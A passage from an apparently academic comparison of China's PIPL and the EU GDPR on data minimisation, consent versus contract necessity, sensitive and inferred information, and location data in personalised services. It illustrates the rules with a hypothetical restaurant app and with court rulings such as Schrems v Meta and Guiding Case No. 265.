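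Article 25 requires controllers to build this assessment into their systems. When designing a service and while running it, they must take suitable technical and organisational measures, considering the available technology, the cost, the risks and the nature of the processing. Under Article 25(2), the default settings must restrict processing to the data necessary for each specific purpose. This restriction applies to the amount of data, the extent of its use, how long the controller keeps it and who can access it. This resembles China's split between basic and extended functions, but the controller must decide for itself what the default service needs.

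The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, applied data minimisation to personalised advertising in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21). The Austrian privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems had sued Meta over its use of his data on Facebook. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024), Meta also collected data outside Facebook, through cookies, "like" buttons and invisible pixels on other companies' websites. Loading a page with a "like" button sent Meta the page's address, the time and the visitor's IP address, even if the visitor didn't click the button. Meta could infer from such data that Schrems was interested in topics connected with sexual orientation, although he had never mentioned his own sexual orientation on his profile.

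On 4 October 2024 the Court ruled that data minimisation bars a platform from combining and analysing all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising without a time limit or any distinction by type of data. The ruling covers data collected both on and off the platform. The Court held that storing users' data for an unlimited period for this purpose interferes disproportionately with their rights, as does using all of it "irrespective of the level of sensitivity of the data" (quoted in the National Law Review's *CJEU Rules that Principle of Minimization Limits the Personal Data*, 2024).

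The Court separately considered Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion in 2019. The remark may have made that fact public, but it did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation for advertising.

The ruling rejects Meta's unlimited use of personal data for personalised advertising but sets no maximum retention period. National courts must decide whether a particular period is reasonable. According to datenrecht, a Swiss site on data law, the Court treated Meta's unlimited use as unlawful in itself and did not leave that question to a national court's balancing of interests.

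noyb's *CJEU* (2024), a statement from the privacy group that Schrems founded, argues that the limit applies whatever the legal basis, so even users who consent to personalised advertising do not authorise the indefinite use of their data. That follows from the structure of the GDPR, in which data minimisation and the need for a legal ground are separate requirements. The PIPL has a similar structure. Consent satisfies Article 13, but it doesn't remove the limits in Articles 6 and 19. A Chinese user who turns on personalised ranking should therefore not be taken to have agreed to the permanent use of every order she has ever placed.

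Under either law, the restaurant app would need to decide separately which data it uses for advertising. It might use three months of ordinary orders but exclude searches for meals suitable for kidney patients. Combining every order, search and visit to another website in one permanent advertising profile would repeat the practice the Court rejected.

### Fixed lists or a case-by-case test

A fixed list lets operators and inspectors quickly check which data counts as necessary. Bird & Bird's *A curb on what personal information is necessary for your app* called the CAC's earlier draft of the list practical guidance because its requirements were fairly prescriptive. A small company can look up its type of app without paying a lawyer to interpret "necessary", and an inspector can apply the same standard to hundreds of apps.

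Without such a list, a dispute about French train tickets went to the Court of Justice. Mondaq's *CJEU rules on gender identity data in rail transport ticket purchases* describes how the operator SNCF Connect required online customers to choose "Mr" or "Ms", and the association Mousse objected that nobody needs a title to travel. The Court's judgment of January 2025 stressed that companies may collect only what is strictly needed. The Chinese entry for transport tickets includes a name, an identity document and a passenger type such as child or student, but no title, so an inspector could have settled the question quickly. However, the entry also allows companies to collect identity document numbers whether or not a particular journey requires them, and a case-by-case test could examine that.

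Lists also become outdated. The CAC's December 2020 draft had 38 types and the final version added only show tickets, so there is no entry for AI chatbots. Apps that combine many services are also difficult to classify. GB/T 41391 fills some of these gaps by looking at users' main purpose, but that requires the judgement the list was supposed to avoid, and the result may differ from the list. If most people open a short-video app for its personalised feed, the feed is arguably their main purpose, even though the list includes only search and playback.

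The European test can address how data from many sources is combined, how sensitive particular records are and how long data is stored. The Chinese list covers none of these. The European test's main weakness is that getting an answer can take years. According to noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025), Schrems's case lasted eleven years and cost more than €200,000, for €500 in damages. The final ruling required valid consent for personalised advertising and separate treatment of sensitive data, but noyb reports no specific time limit for using data in advertising.

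For personalisation, the list works better for limiting what data a service may demand before someone can use it, while a case-by-case test is better suited to limiting how much data a personalised feature may use once the user turns it on. China has both, because Article 6 still applies beyond the list. Under the list, the restaurant app does not need a customer's past orders to deliver a meal, but whether its ranking may use three months or three years of those orders has to be decided under Article 6.

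## Consent and necessity: may a service insist on personalising?

A handler that has a clear purpose and little data still needs a legal ground for using that data. For a commercial service in China, the ground is usually the user's consent or a contract with her. She can refuse consent, but if the company needs her data for the contract, it doesn't have to ask for consent and may turn her away if she withholds the data. Companies therefore have a reason to argue that personalisation is the service they contracted to provide.

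### The legal grounds in Article 13

Article 13 of the PIPL, in Creemers and Webster's translation, lists seven grounds, and a handler needs at least one of them. Several have a close counterpart in Article 6(1) of the GDPR:

| Ground in PIPL Article 13 | Nearest GDPR ground | Possible use in the restaurant app |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Consent | Ranking restaurants by past orders |
| Need to conclude or perform a contract with the person, or to manage staff under lawful labour rules and collective contracts | Contract, for the first part | Using an address to deliver a meal |
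| Need to fulfil a legal duty | Legal obligation or public task | Keeping records that a law requires |
| Need to respond to a public health incident, or to protect life, health or property in an emergency | Vital interests, in part | Warning customers about contaminated food |
| News reporting and similar activities in the public interest, within a reasonable scope | No direct match | None |
| Use of information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope | No direct match | Showing a critic's published review |
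| Other cases in laws or administrative regulations | No direct match | Only what the legislature or State Council adds |

The main GDPR ground missing from the PIPL is "legitimate interests". An EU operator that wants to study past orders for signs of stolen payment cards can argue that its interest in preventing fraud outweighs the effect on customers. A Chinese operator can't rely on that argument. It has to show that the analysis is necessary for the contract or a legal duty, or ask for consent. Companies can't use the last item in the PIPL's Article 13 to add grounds of their own.

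According to an article from the privacy association IAPP, consent is the safer legal basis in China because the CAC has experience interpreting and enforcing consent rules but has published little on contracts. Companies therefore have a reason to request consent even when they may not need it, which probably adds to the requests users approve without reading.

### Valid consent and the right to refuse

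Article 14 of the PIPL requires consent to be voluntary, explicit and fully informed. Some acts, such as handling sensitive information, also require separate consent. The GDPR similarly requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

Article 15 of the PIPL lets people withdraw consent and requires handlers to provide a convenient way to do so. If a user can turn on personalised ranking with one tap but must phone customer service to turn it off, the operator has probably failed this requirement. The GDPR is more precise, requiring that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it.

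Under Article 16, a handler may not refuse someone a product or service because they decline or withdraw consent to the processing of their personal information, unless the handler needs that information to provide the product or service. The restaurant app can therefore turn away a delivery customer who won't give an address, but not one who refuses to have her past orders analysed. Jiang reports that the CAC's draft app rules of January 2026 would repeat this ban.

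The GDPR has no equally direct ban. Under Article 7(4), whether a company makes its service conditional on consent to unnecessary processing is an important factor in judging whether that consent is free. According to the ruling reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, users can validly consent to processing by a dominant social network, but the network must prove that they had a free choice, and its dominance counts in deciding whether they did.

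*EUCJ judgement* (Radel-Cormann, 2024) reports that since November 2023, Facebook's terms have treated people who choose the free service over a paid subscription as consenting to personalised advertising. Article 16 of the PIPL does not address whether an app may charge people who refuse consent. A small fee might be defensible, but one that few users could afford would be hard to distinguish from refusing them the service.

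### The argument that personalisation is the service

Both the contract ground in Article 13 and the exception in Article 16 depend on what is necessary. A platform that wants to make profiling compulsory can argue as follows:

1. A handler may use information without consent if it needs that information to perform a contract with the person.
2. The contract is for the service that the platform offers and the user accepts.
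3. The platform offers personalised recommendations.
4. Nobody can make personalised recommendations without information about the person.
5. The platform therefore needs the profile to perform the contract, and may refuse users who won't allow it.

The argument is most convincing for a video app that consists of a single feed, with no search box, catalogue or list of friends. The user opens it, a program picks a video, and her reaction determines the next one. Without a profile, the app could show everyone the most popular videos, but many users would consider that a different and much worse product. The operator of such an app hasn't relabelled an ordinary service to avoid asking for consent.

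Some services also clearly need personal details. A meal planner cannot avoid foods a customer is allergic to without knowing what they are. Personalisation therefore seems to be necessary for a contract in some cases.

A platform's own description of its service should not settle what the contract is for. If it did, a weather app could demand its users' ages and hobbies by calling itself a personalised service. IAPP describes Chinese guidelines on notice and consent under which processing is necessary only if it relates to the core of the product and has the least impact in the types, amount and frequency of data used. A privacy policy also doesn't count as a contract, so a company can't make profiling a contractual duty just by describing it there.

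Even a single-feed app faces two obstacles in China if it claims that it needs to profile users. The 2021 list of necessary information defines the basic function of short-video apps as search and playback, which need no personal information. Article 24 of the PIPL also requires services that push information through automated decisions to offer an option that does not target personal characteristics, or a convenient way to refuse. A platform can hardly claim that it needs profiling to operate when the law requires it to let users avoid being profiled. The option to refuse would add nothing if it only meant leaving the app, which users could already do.

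### The English-learning app

A Chinese court considered the argument in a case that a user surnamed Luo brought against a technology company in Shenzhen. According to China Daily's *SPC emphasizes need to protect personal information* (2025), the company operated two English-learning apps and had collected two of Luo's phone numbers at an offline event. In January 2021 it used them to open accounts for him and sent him several text messages. Luo was unhappy but logged in to find out what was happening.

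According to the Beijing Internet Court's own case collection, *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories*, he entered his user name and password and then saw questions about such things as his occupation, his purpose in learning and his level of English. He had to answer them, and then give his name, before he could reach the home page. There was no option to skip or decline and no request for consent.

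The company argued that collecting these labels was necessary for the service because it had to recommend content suited to each user's needs. It also argued that Luo had agreed by filling in the answers himself.

The court rejected the necessity defence on two grounds. First, under the 2021 list, learning apps need only a registered user's phone number. Second, the court said that both the PIPL and the Personal Information Security Specification prevent a company from making personalised recommendations the only way to receive information. The company therefore could not justify compulsory profiling by saying that it had only one business model.

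The court then found that the product's basic function was to provide online course videos and related material, while the profile improved the experience by recommending suitable courses. In the court's view, a contract can require data for the basic service and for additional functions that users choose when they have a real option. There was no evidence that Luo had chosen tailored recommendations.

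The consent defence also failed. The company had created the account itself, so Luo never went through the normal registration page, where users tick a box to consent. The court added that ticking the box would not have amounted to valid consent, because users who can log in only by supplying unnecessary details are acting under pressure.

The court ordered the company to give Luo a copy of his information, stop the infringement, delete the information, apologise and pay him 2,900 yuan (about $407), the full amount he had claimed. The court describes the case as China's first on forced collection of profile information to be decided under the Civil Code. Its reasoning also draws on the PIPL, although the events took place before that law came into force.

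The judgment dates from August 2022, and the Supreme People's Court made it Guiding Case No. 265 on 28 August 2025. CMS's *China's Supreme Court releases six Guiding Cases on data rights* explains that guiding cases steer the decisions of lower courts, so the judgment has influence well beyond one learning app. China Justice Observer's *China's Top Court Defines Legal Boundaries for Data Rights* (2026) summarises the test, under which data is necessary for the contract if the core functions would not work without it.

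Under this test, most apps cannot show that personalisation is necessary. The restaurant app, for example, can take an order without knowing the customer's tastes. The test is less decisive for the single-feed video app, because course videos are obviously useful without a profile and the court did not have to decide what the core of a pure recommendation service is. The court's remarks about having only one business model suggest that such an app would also lose.

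### Where Chinese courts have found data necessary

In Guiding Case No. 266, published on the same day, the court instead ruled for the company. A user surnamed Huang had objected to its collection of credit information for a service that let customers pay after use. *A New Breakthrough* (Xu, 2025) reports that the court held that the company needed to assess creditworthiness to decide whether to advance the money and to control its risk, and that it had used the least intrusive method and given clear notice. CMS adds that the disclosures must be conspicuous, for example in bold or coloured text, and that users must be able to opt out.

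The cases are consistent because the company would have had no basis for deciding whether to lend without the credit data, while the learning app could have played the same videos to everyone. If the restaurant app introduced a "pay next month" option, it could probably check the credit of customers who chose it, but it could not require the same check from customers who pay when they order.

The Guangzhou Internet Court made a similar distinction in a case about a single hotel booking. A customer surnamed Wang used an international hotel group's app to reserve a room abroad. According to the Shenzhen justice bureau's summary, the court held that sending his details overseas for the reservation was necessary for the contract and did not need separate consent. But the group also sent data to a company in the United States and Ireland for marketing, which was unlawful because it went beyond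 the contract and he had not separately consented.

Hunton Andrews Kurth's *The First Case in China on Personal Information Protection* reports that the judge called contract necessity "an objective necessity", to be assessed from the contract's purpose. The hotel group argued that its data sharing was normal in the industry. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) notes that the court rejected this argument and held that marketing and customer profiling exceeded the minimum needed for the booking.

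### Personalised content and the EU's highest court

The leading EU judgment on the same issue is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), of 4 July 2023. In 2019, Germany's competition authority objected to Meta collecting data from its other services and from outside websites and apps, and linking it to users' Facebook accounts. The authority found that users had not validly consented, so the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether Meta could rely on other legal grounds.

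A company can rely on the contract ground only if the processing is "objectively indispensable" to a purpose integral to what the user has contracted for. The company must show that it could not deliver the main subject of the contract without the processing, and that no workable, less intrusive alternative exists. Being mentioned in the contract or being useful is not enough to justify the processing. If a contract covers several services that can operate independently, each needs its own assessment.

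Meta had argued that personalised content was part of its service. The Court accepted that users found it useful but said it did not appear necessary for a social network, because Meta could offer an equivalent version of the service without personalised content. The Court left the final decision on the facts to the German court.

Lawyers disagree about when a service can still rely on the contract to justify personalising. Keller and Heckman's *Contract legal ground new CJEU ruling creates risks re personalisation* reads the general test as allowing this if the company's description of the service is not artificial and it has objective reasons for building the service that way. The firm still treats the Court's remarks on personalised content as a significant caveat. Barczentewicz, in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case*, asks whether those remarks extend to first-party data,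 which a platform collects through its own service. The single-feed video app's best argument would be that they do not, since it might use only reactions to its own videos. It would still have to explain why a feed of popular videos is not a workable alternative.

The Court then considered legitimate interests, which a Chinese court would not reach. A company relying on this ground must tell users which interest it is pursuing, process only the data strictly necessary for that interest, and show that users' rights do not outweigh it. The Court linked the necessity condition to data minimisation, so a company that could achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means fails the test.

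The Court did not accept Meta's case for personalising advertising without consent, even though the advertising pays for a free service. IAPP's *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms* lists the Court's reasons: users would not reasonably expect this use without their consent, the processing was potentially unlimited, and it could make people feel constantly watched in their private lives. These reasons depend heavily on the scale of Meta's tracking. An EU restaurant app that ranks restaurants using only orders made through it would have a stronger case, because customers are more likely to expect this and it affects them less.

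In *Mousse* (C-394/23), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same tests to a much smaller piece of data, the "Mr" or "Ms" that SNCF Connect required from people buying French train tickets so that it could personalise its messages. The French data protection authority had rejected a complaint in 2021, but the Court took a stricter view in January 2025. According to the Court's press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), a rail company can perform its contract while using a generic, inclusive greeting, so personalising by gender does not appear indispensable.

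Legitimate interests could not justify the practice if the company had not told customers which interest it was pursuing when it collected their data, if it used more data than strictly necessary, or if customers' rights outweighed that interest, particularly where there was a risk of discrimination based on gender identity. Helbing also notes in *CJEU, judgment of 9 January 2025, C-394/23, Mousse* that unnecessary processing does not become necessary because customers may object later.

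Luo's case would probably have ended the same way in the EU. The Beijing court used the regulators' list and then separated the basic function from the improvement. An EU court would have looked for a workable alternative and found that the service could show every learner the same courses. Under both approaches, data is not necessary merely because a company built its product to use it. IAPP reports that Chinese policymakers and experts have reacted favourably to the EU interpretation, and that some thought existing Chinese guidance already imposed a similar standard.

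The two laws differ more when profiling is useful, modest and expected. An EU company that cannot show that profiling is necessary for a contract can still try to rely on its legitimate interests, while a Chinese company normally has to ask for consent and accept a refusal. In this respect the PIPL gives users a firmer right to an unpersonalised service.

### Does clicking "agree" undo minimisation?

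If nearly everyone clicks "agree", the right to refuse may achieve little. A company could list in its privacy policy every kind of data it wants, get consent from almost all its users, and assume it need do nothing more.

The objection is right about how people behave. 张梓萱 (2025), in *电子合同格式条款的订入控制*, a Chinese article on standard terms in electronic contracts, observes that these terms are long and full of jargon and people have too little economic incentive to read them. 张 proposes treating a click as acceptance of the terms that a person could reasonably expect. The PIPL as written is more demanding because it requires consent to be given with full knowledge, and few clicks would meet that requirement if regulators applied it literally.

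Consent gives a service a legal ground for processing personal data, but both laws separately limit how much it may process. Nothing in Article 13 of the PIPL exempts handlers from this limit when they have obtained consent.

The two requirements should be kept separate because a user can decide whether she wants personalised suggestions but cannot know whether they require three months or three years of her order history. The operator can test this, so it makes sense to hold the operator responsible for the amount of data.

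In practice, the limit is weaker than this suggests, because consent can widen the purpose and a wider purpose justifies more data. A user who agrees to "restaurant ranking, offers and advertising" allows more data use than one who agrees only to "restaurant ranking", though both may have tapped the same button equally quickly.

Most of the Chinese cases described so far also concern people who had no real choice or did not know what was happening. Luo could not skip the questions, the running app in Zhejiang required several permissions at once, and the property company in Chongqing had not obtained separate consent for its use of faces. The Beijing court did not have to decide how much a learning app may collect from someone who freely chooses tailored courses. Its reasoning suggests that such a user could lawfully have supplied the details the company wrongly demanded from Luo.

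The EU has a clearer precedent, because *Schrems v Meta* applied data minimisation directly to the amount of data used for personalised advertising. In China, the text of the PIPL firmly supports the rule that consent doesn't excuse excessive collection, but the rule is less well tested where users consent willingly. For now, it protects people most reliably when an app collects plainly irrelevant data or forces them to provide data. It is much less reliable when a company obtains genuine consent to a broad feature and then collects everything that might improve it.

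## What counts as sensitive information, and whether guesses count

The PIPL sets stricter rules for sensitive personal information. These rules are hard to apply to personalisation because a service can learn a sensitive fact without asking for it. For example, a year of a customer's orders in the restaurant app could make it easy to guess that she has diabetes.

### The harm test in Article 28

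Under Article 28, information is sensitive if leaking it or using it illegally could easily harm a person's dignity or endanger their safety or property. The article gives biometrics, religious belief, "specific identity", health, financial accounts and location tracks as examples, along with all information about children under 14. The list ends with the Chinese equivalent of "etc.", so a handler must also apply the test to information not on it.

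Creemers and Webster's translation has "grave harm", but the Chinese wording that Wang Yuan quotes in *敏感个人信息的概念界定与要素判断* (2022) contains no word for "grave". The word "easily" sets the threshold. Conventus Law's *Sensitive personal information in China* interprets similar wording in a 2024 guide from the standards committee TC260 as requiring harm to be probable, not just possible.

The guide's examples of harm to dignity include doxxing (publishing someone's private details online), fraud, damage to reputation and discrimination. Leaked records of someone's movements can endanger their safety, and leaked account details can cost them money. Wang Yuan argues that the legal test is still vague and may miss new kinds of sensitive information that technology creates.

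### What a handler must do first

If the restaurant app adds a feature that hides unsuitable dishes from customers who enter an illness, Article 28 of the PIPL requires a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and strict protection. "Hiding dishes high in sugar" is a specific purpose, but the operator may struggle to show necessity, because a "low sugar" filter would hide the same dishes without customers having to disclose an illness.

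If the operator can justify asking for the information, it must get separate consent (Article 29), explain why it needs the information and how using it could affect the customer (Article 30), and carry out an impact assessment (Article 55). Any licensing requirements or other restrictions in other laws still apply (Article 32).

It is debatable whether a handler that relies on a contract also needs separate consent. Article 29 requires it without exceptions, but under Article 13 consent is not required when the handler relies on another legal ground. The Future of Privacy Forum reads Article 29 as applying only when the handler relies on consent. The Guangzhou court's ruling on the hotel booking supports a similar approach, since the court did not require separate consent for a transfer abroad that was necessary for the contract. This argument rarely helps with personalised ranking, because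 the delivery contract doesn't require it.

Article 29 requires the further step of written consent only where another law or administrative regulation requires it. Morgan Lewis' *China's New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes Into Effect November 1* (2025) describes the national standard on sensitive information as making written consent the default. The standard is a recommended one, so it cannot create that legal duty, and the firm's examples are specialised, such as collecting human genetic resources.

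All personal information about children under 14 is sensitive, so a 12-year-old's food preferences have the same legal classification as an adult's medical record. Article 31 requires a parent or guardian's consent to handle this information, along with a dedicated set of handling rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts of the law required parental consent only if the handler knew or should have known the child's age. The final text has no such condition, which makes data minimisation harder because an operator may have to collect ages to find out whose data needs a guardian's consent.

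### The GDPR's closed list

Article 9 of the GDPR lists "special categories" of data and prohibits processing them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A company can't add or remove categories by assessing the likely harm. The two lists overlap, but each includes information that the other leaves out:

| Information | PIPL Article 28 | GDPR Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Health, religious belief, biometrics that identify someone | Listed | Listed |
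| Financial accounts | Listed | Not listed |
| Location tracks | Listed | Not listed |
| All information about children under 14 | Listed | Not listed |
| Political opinions and trade union membership | Not listed | Listed |
| Racial or ethnic origin | Not listed | Listed |
| Sexual orientation | Not listed, but among TC260's examples | Listed |

The enacted text of Article 28 does not mention race or ethnicity, although some English summaries of the PIPL, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, quote a version that does. Information missing from the Chinese list can still be sensitive if it meets the harm test. The 2020 version of GB/T 35273 also refers to race, ethnicity and political opinions as sensitive data in a clause on publishing analyses of Chinese citizens.

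If a news app in the EU labels readers by political opinion to recommend articles, it needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, usually explicit consent. In China, the label might also count as sensitive, but Article 28 of the PIPL doesn't list political opinion, so the app would first have to assess whether leaking or misusing the label could easily harm the reader.

The reverse is true if the restaurant app uses a record of a customer's movements to predict where she will want lunch. In China, that record is on the statutory list, so the operator should obtain separate consent. In the EU, it is normally ordinary personal data, and the operator could try to rely on its legitimate interests. But the record would become special category data if, for example, it revealed regular visits to a clinic.

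### The national standard on sensitive information

GB/T 45574-2025 explains how to apply Article 28. According to DLA Piper's *China definition and handling of sensitive personal information helpfully clarified* (2025), it essentially adopts the method and examples of TC260's 2024 guide. Mayer Brown's *PRC Guidelines on Identifying Sensitive Personal Information* (2024) lists the guide's eight categories, with examples such as these:

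| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Faces, fingerprints, voiceprints, genes |
| Religious belief | Religion, religious activities, special religious practices |
| Specific identity | Disability, occupations that are unsuitable for disclosure |
| Medical and health | Symptoms, medical history, disease risk, medication records |
| Financial accounts | Account numbers, passwords, income details |
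| Location tracks | Continuous, precise records of movement |
| Children under 14 | Any personal information |
| Other | ID-card photos, sexual orientation, criminal records |

Under the guide, the listed examples are presumed sensitive, but a handler may treat one as ordinary if it has sufficient evidence that a leak or misuse would not easily cause harm. An unlisted item is sensitive if it meets the harm test or a law classifies it as sensitive. CMS's *China Releases Practical Guide for Identifying Sensitive Personal Information* gives the example of car industry rules, which classify vehicle tracks as sensitive, as well as audio, video and images of drivers and passengers.

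The new list is narrower than the one in GB/T 35273. The older standard included transaction and consumption records, web browsing history, contact lists and food allergies, none of which the 2024 guide lists. Weight, height and blood pressure are also ordinary information unless they relate to illness or treatment. Most of the information the restaurant app holds about a customer, including her orders, is therefore no longer on the list.

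Even so, it is not always safe to treat her orders as ordinary information. The older version of GB/T 35273 still applies while its revision is pending, so two recommended standards classify purchase records differently. Morgan Lewis warns that local CAC offices may interpret the changes differently. Courts may also consider the standards. In *Judicial Application of Technical Standards in Personal Information Protection Cases*, Zhou, Meng and Li (2025) recommend that judges first identify the legal basis for a decision and then work out how a standard connects to it. Under that approach, judges would apply Article 28's harm test before turning to either standard's list.

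The standard also covers how to collect sensitive information. Handlers should:

- use ordinary information if it can achieve the same purpose
- collect sensitive information only while someone is using the function that needs it
- offer a separate choice for each purpose, so that consent to dietary filtering doesn't also cover advertising.

### When ordinary data becomes sensitive

Handlers must also consider what their data reveals when combined. CMS gives the example of a name, a workplace and a phone number, which may each be ordinary but carry more risk together because they make a person easier to identify. If leaking or misusing the combination could easily cause harm, the handler should protect the whole set as sensitive.

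Combining data can also turn a weak guess into a strong one. Suppose 100 of the restaurant app's 1,000 customers have diabetes. Half of those 100 regularly order low-sugar meals, compared with 10% of the other 900. If the app labelled everyone who regularly orders these meals as diabetic, it would label 50 people correctly and 90 wrongly, so about 36% of the labels would be right.

A second sign is a search for "meals for diabetics", which 30% of the customers with diabetes have made but only 1% of the others. If searches and orders are unrelated within each group, about 15 people with diabetes and one without show both signs, so a guess based on both is right about 94% of the time. Neither an order nor a search is on the standard's list, but together they come close to disclosing a diagnosis.

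The standard sets no percentage at which a combination of data becomes sensitive, and accuracy alone shouldn't decide this. A guess with 36% accuracy could still do harm if an insurer used it to refuse cover, while a guess with 94% accuracy that someone likes noodles is harmless.

### Is a guess about diabetes sensitive under the PIPL?

Suppose the app uses this method to tag a customer as "probably diabetic" when she has never mentioned her health. Articles 28 to 32 of the PIPL do not specify whether inferred information counts as sensitive, but there are good reasons to think it does.

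The definition depends on the consequences of a leak or misuse, not on how the handler obtained the information. An employer could discriminate against the customer after seeing the tag, just as it could after seeing a medical record. If inferred information were exempt, a handler could also avoid Article 29 by guessing information it would otherwise have to ask for.

The standards support this interpretation. GB/T 35273 gives user profiles and tags as examples of information that a handler can create by processing other data. Under the standard, such information is sensitive if it meets the same harm criteria, and the handler must then follow the rules for sensitive information. TC260's newer examples of health information include "disease risk", which describes a prediction of diabetes fairly well.

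There are also arguments against treating the tag as sensitive. The customer may prefer food with less sugar, or be ordering for her father. A tag that is usually wrong reveals little about her health, and Article 28 covers only information that could easily cause harm. The 2024 guide also left out purchase records and browsing history. If every health-related guess from those records were sensitive, leaving them out would achieve much less than it appears to.

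These arguments are stronger for the order history than for the tag. The operator can reasonably treat a list of noodle dishes as ordinary information, but once it records "probably diabetic", it has made a statement about someone's health. That statement can cause harm even if it is wrong, because a person can suffer discrimination over an illness they don't have. Article 8 of the PIPL separately requires handlers to ensure the quality of personal information and avoid harm from inaccuracies. The better view is therefore that the diabetes tag is sensitive, unless the operator can show that a leak or misuse would not easily cause harm.

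The operator would then need separate consent before making the inference, so it would have to offer the feature to everyone and run the prediction only for those who agreed. If it first identified likely diabetics and asked only them, it would already have processed the information, and the request would disclose the guess.

### Halal food and religion

Halal orders are harder to classify. Many people eat at halal restaurants because they like the food, so "often orders halal noodles" is weak evidence of a customer's religion. But the tag "Muslim" directly describes a religious belief and could expose the customer to discrimination even if it were wrong.

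A customer who sets the app to show only halal food falls between these cases. TC260's examples include "special religious practices", and a consistently halal diet could be one, so the setting could be sensitive even if the operator never infers her religion. If she chooses it after a clear explanation, her choice may count as separate consent, because the standard allows people to consent by actively submitting information. That consent would cover filtering the menu, but not selling advertisements for religious holidays.

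SESEC's *Standard for Security Requirements on Processing of Sensitive Personal Information* reports that the standard strictly bans profiling or recommendations based on religious or identity data, while DLA Piper describes the rule on identity data as a recommendation. Neither version would be binding in itself, but an operator that recommended restaurants because it had labelled someone Muslim would struggle to show that this was necessary when it could use the halal setting.

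### The EU Court's answer

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered inferred information in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022, C-184/20). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required heads of organisations that received public funds to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse, cohabitee or partner. OT had not submitted a declaration and challenged the commission's finding that he had broken the law.

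Readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, although the name isn't in itself information about sexual orientation. The Lithuanian court asked whether publishing such data counted as processing special categories of data.

Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Revealing" suggests that indirect disclosure is enough, whereas "concerning" suggests a more direct connection, so one could argue that guesses about the second group do not count. The Court acknowledged the difference in wording but declined to give some categories weaker protection. It noted that the GDPR defines data "concerning health" as data that "reveal" someone's health status, and that the law is meant to ensure a high level of protection.

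On 1 August 2022 the Court ruled that publishing data that could indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special category data. It also found that publishing the partner's name appeared to go beyond what was strictly necessary, because a generic reference to a "spouse" or "partner", together with the relevant interests, could serve the anti-corruption purpose. This would reveal less about both people, so data minimisation can prevent a sensitive inference as well as reduce the amount of data.

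In the EU, the tags "probably diabetic" and "Muslim" would therefore very likely be special category data. The judgment may also cover the order history itself, since someone could deduce the same facts from it. But the case concerned information about named people that anyone could read online. The Court did not decide how accurate an inference must be, or how its reasoning applies to a private database when nobody has tried to infer such facts from it.

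### Would nearly all profiling become sensitive?

Almost any detailed record can reveal something sensitive. Meal times may suggest religious fasting, a delivery district may suggest income, and a preference for soft food may suggest illness. If the possibility of such an inference is enough to make data sensitive, every profile may count as sensitive. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes the Court's interpretation as very broad and predicts a significant impact on organisations. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* also predicts far-reaching consequences.

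This would be a particular problem for EU companies that rely on a contract or legitimate interests to personalise, because neither is an exception to Article 9. A Chinese operator usually needs consent for personalised ranking anyway, so it would mainly have to add a separate consent request, a fuller explanation and an impact assessment. But if every feature came with a warning about sensitive information, users would probably stop reading the warnings, including the ones about their health.

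The PIPL has a better answer to this objection than the GDPR because its test is how easily the information could lead to harm. The tag "likes spicy food" may correlate slightly with where someone grew up, but leaking it would rarely hurt anyone. An operator can therefore treat the tag as ordinary information while still accepting that inferences can be sensitive.

Some Chinese scholars would also consider context. Wang Liming argues in *敏感个人信息保护的基本问题* (2022) that the statutory criteria should come first but that context should also matter. Wang Yuan proposes considering the person concerned, the handler, third parties, the nature of the information and the purpose of its use. On this approach, a month's record of low-sugar orders might be ordinary information when the app uses it to sort a menu, but sensitive when the app passes it to a health insurer.

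Judging sensitivity by context makes the result less predictable and gives operators room to decide in their own favour. An inspector can check a database for the tag "diabetic" much more easily than judge every possible use of an order history. The guide limits this discretion for listed items by requiring evidence before a handler treats them as ordinary, but it offers less help with unlisted data that becomes revealing when combined.

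Systems that don't use readable tags are the hardest case. The ranking model may represent the customer as a row of numbers and move low-sugar dishes up the menu without anyone labelling her diabetic. Most such rows shouldn't count as sensitive under the PIPL, because a thief could learn little from them. But they should count, even without a written tag, if the operator trains a program to identify diabetics from the numbers or if outsiders could easily do so.

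For the restaurant app, the safest approach is to predict which dishes a customer will order without predicting why. The app can learn that she likes low-sugar meals, block tags for illnesses and religions, and delete old orders that no longer improve the ranking. If it only blocked the tags, those orders would stay in the database, where an employee or a thief could still use them to guess her illness or religion.

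## Location: from a single position to a record of movements

The PIPL lists location tracks as sensitive information but does not mention single positions. The restaurant app needs a customer's position to find noodle shops near her. If it stores each position under her account, it gradually builds a record of where she works, sleeps and sees a doctor. How strictly the law treats location data therefore depends on how precise the positions are, how often the app reads them and whether it keeps them.

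### Four degrees of detail

A "fix" is one reading of a device's position. Location data ranges from a rough guess at the user's city to a continuous record of her movements:

| Degree | Example | What it can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| City-level position | "Shanghai" | Very little about one person |
| One precise fix | The coordinates of an office at ten past twelve | Where she is at that moment |
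| Repeated fixes | One reading each time she opens the app | Places she returns to, such as her home and workplace |
| Location track | A reading every few seconds on her way home | Her routes, stops and habits |

A phone can find its position by measuring how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. It can also compare nearby Wi-Fi hotspots and phone masts with a database of their locations. Apple's *关于你定位信息的隐私*, a statement to Chinese users about location privacy, explains that finding a position by satellite alone can take several minutes, while using stored hotspot and mast positions cuts this to a few seconds. The operating system then passes the coordinates to apps that have permission. An app without permission can usually still estimate the city from the phone's IP address.

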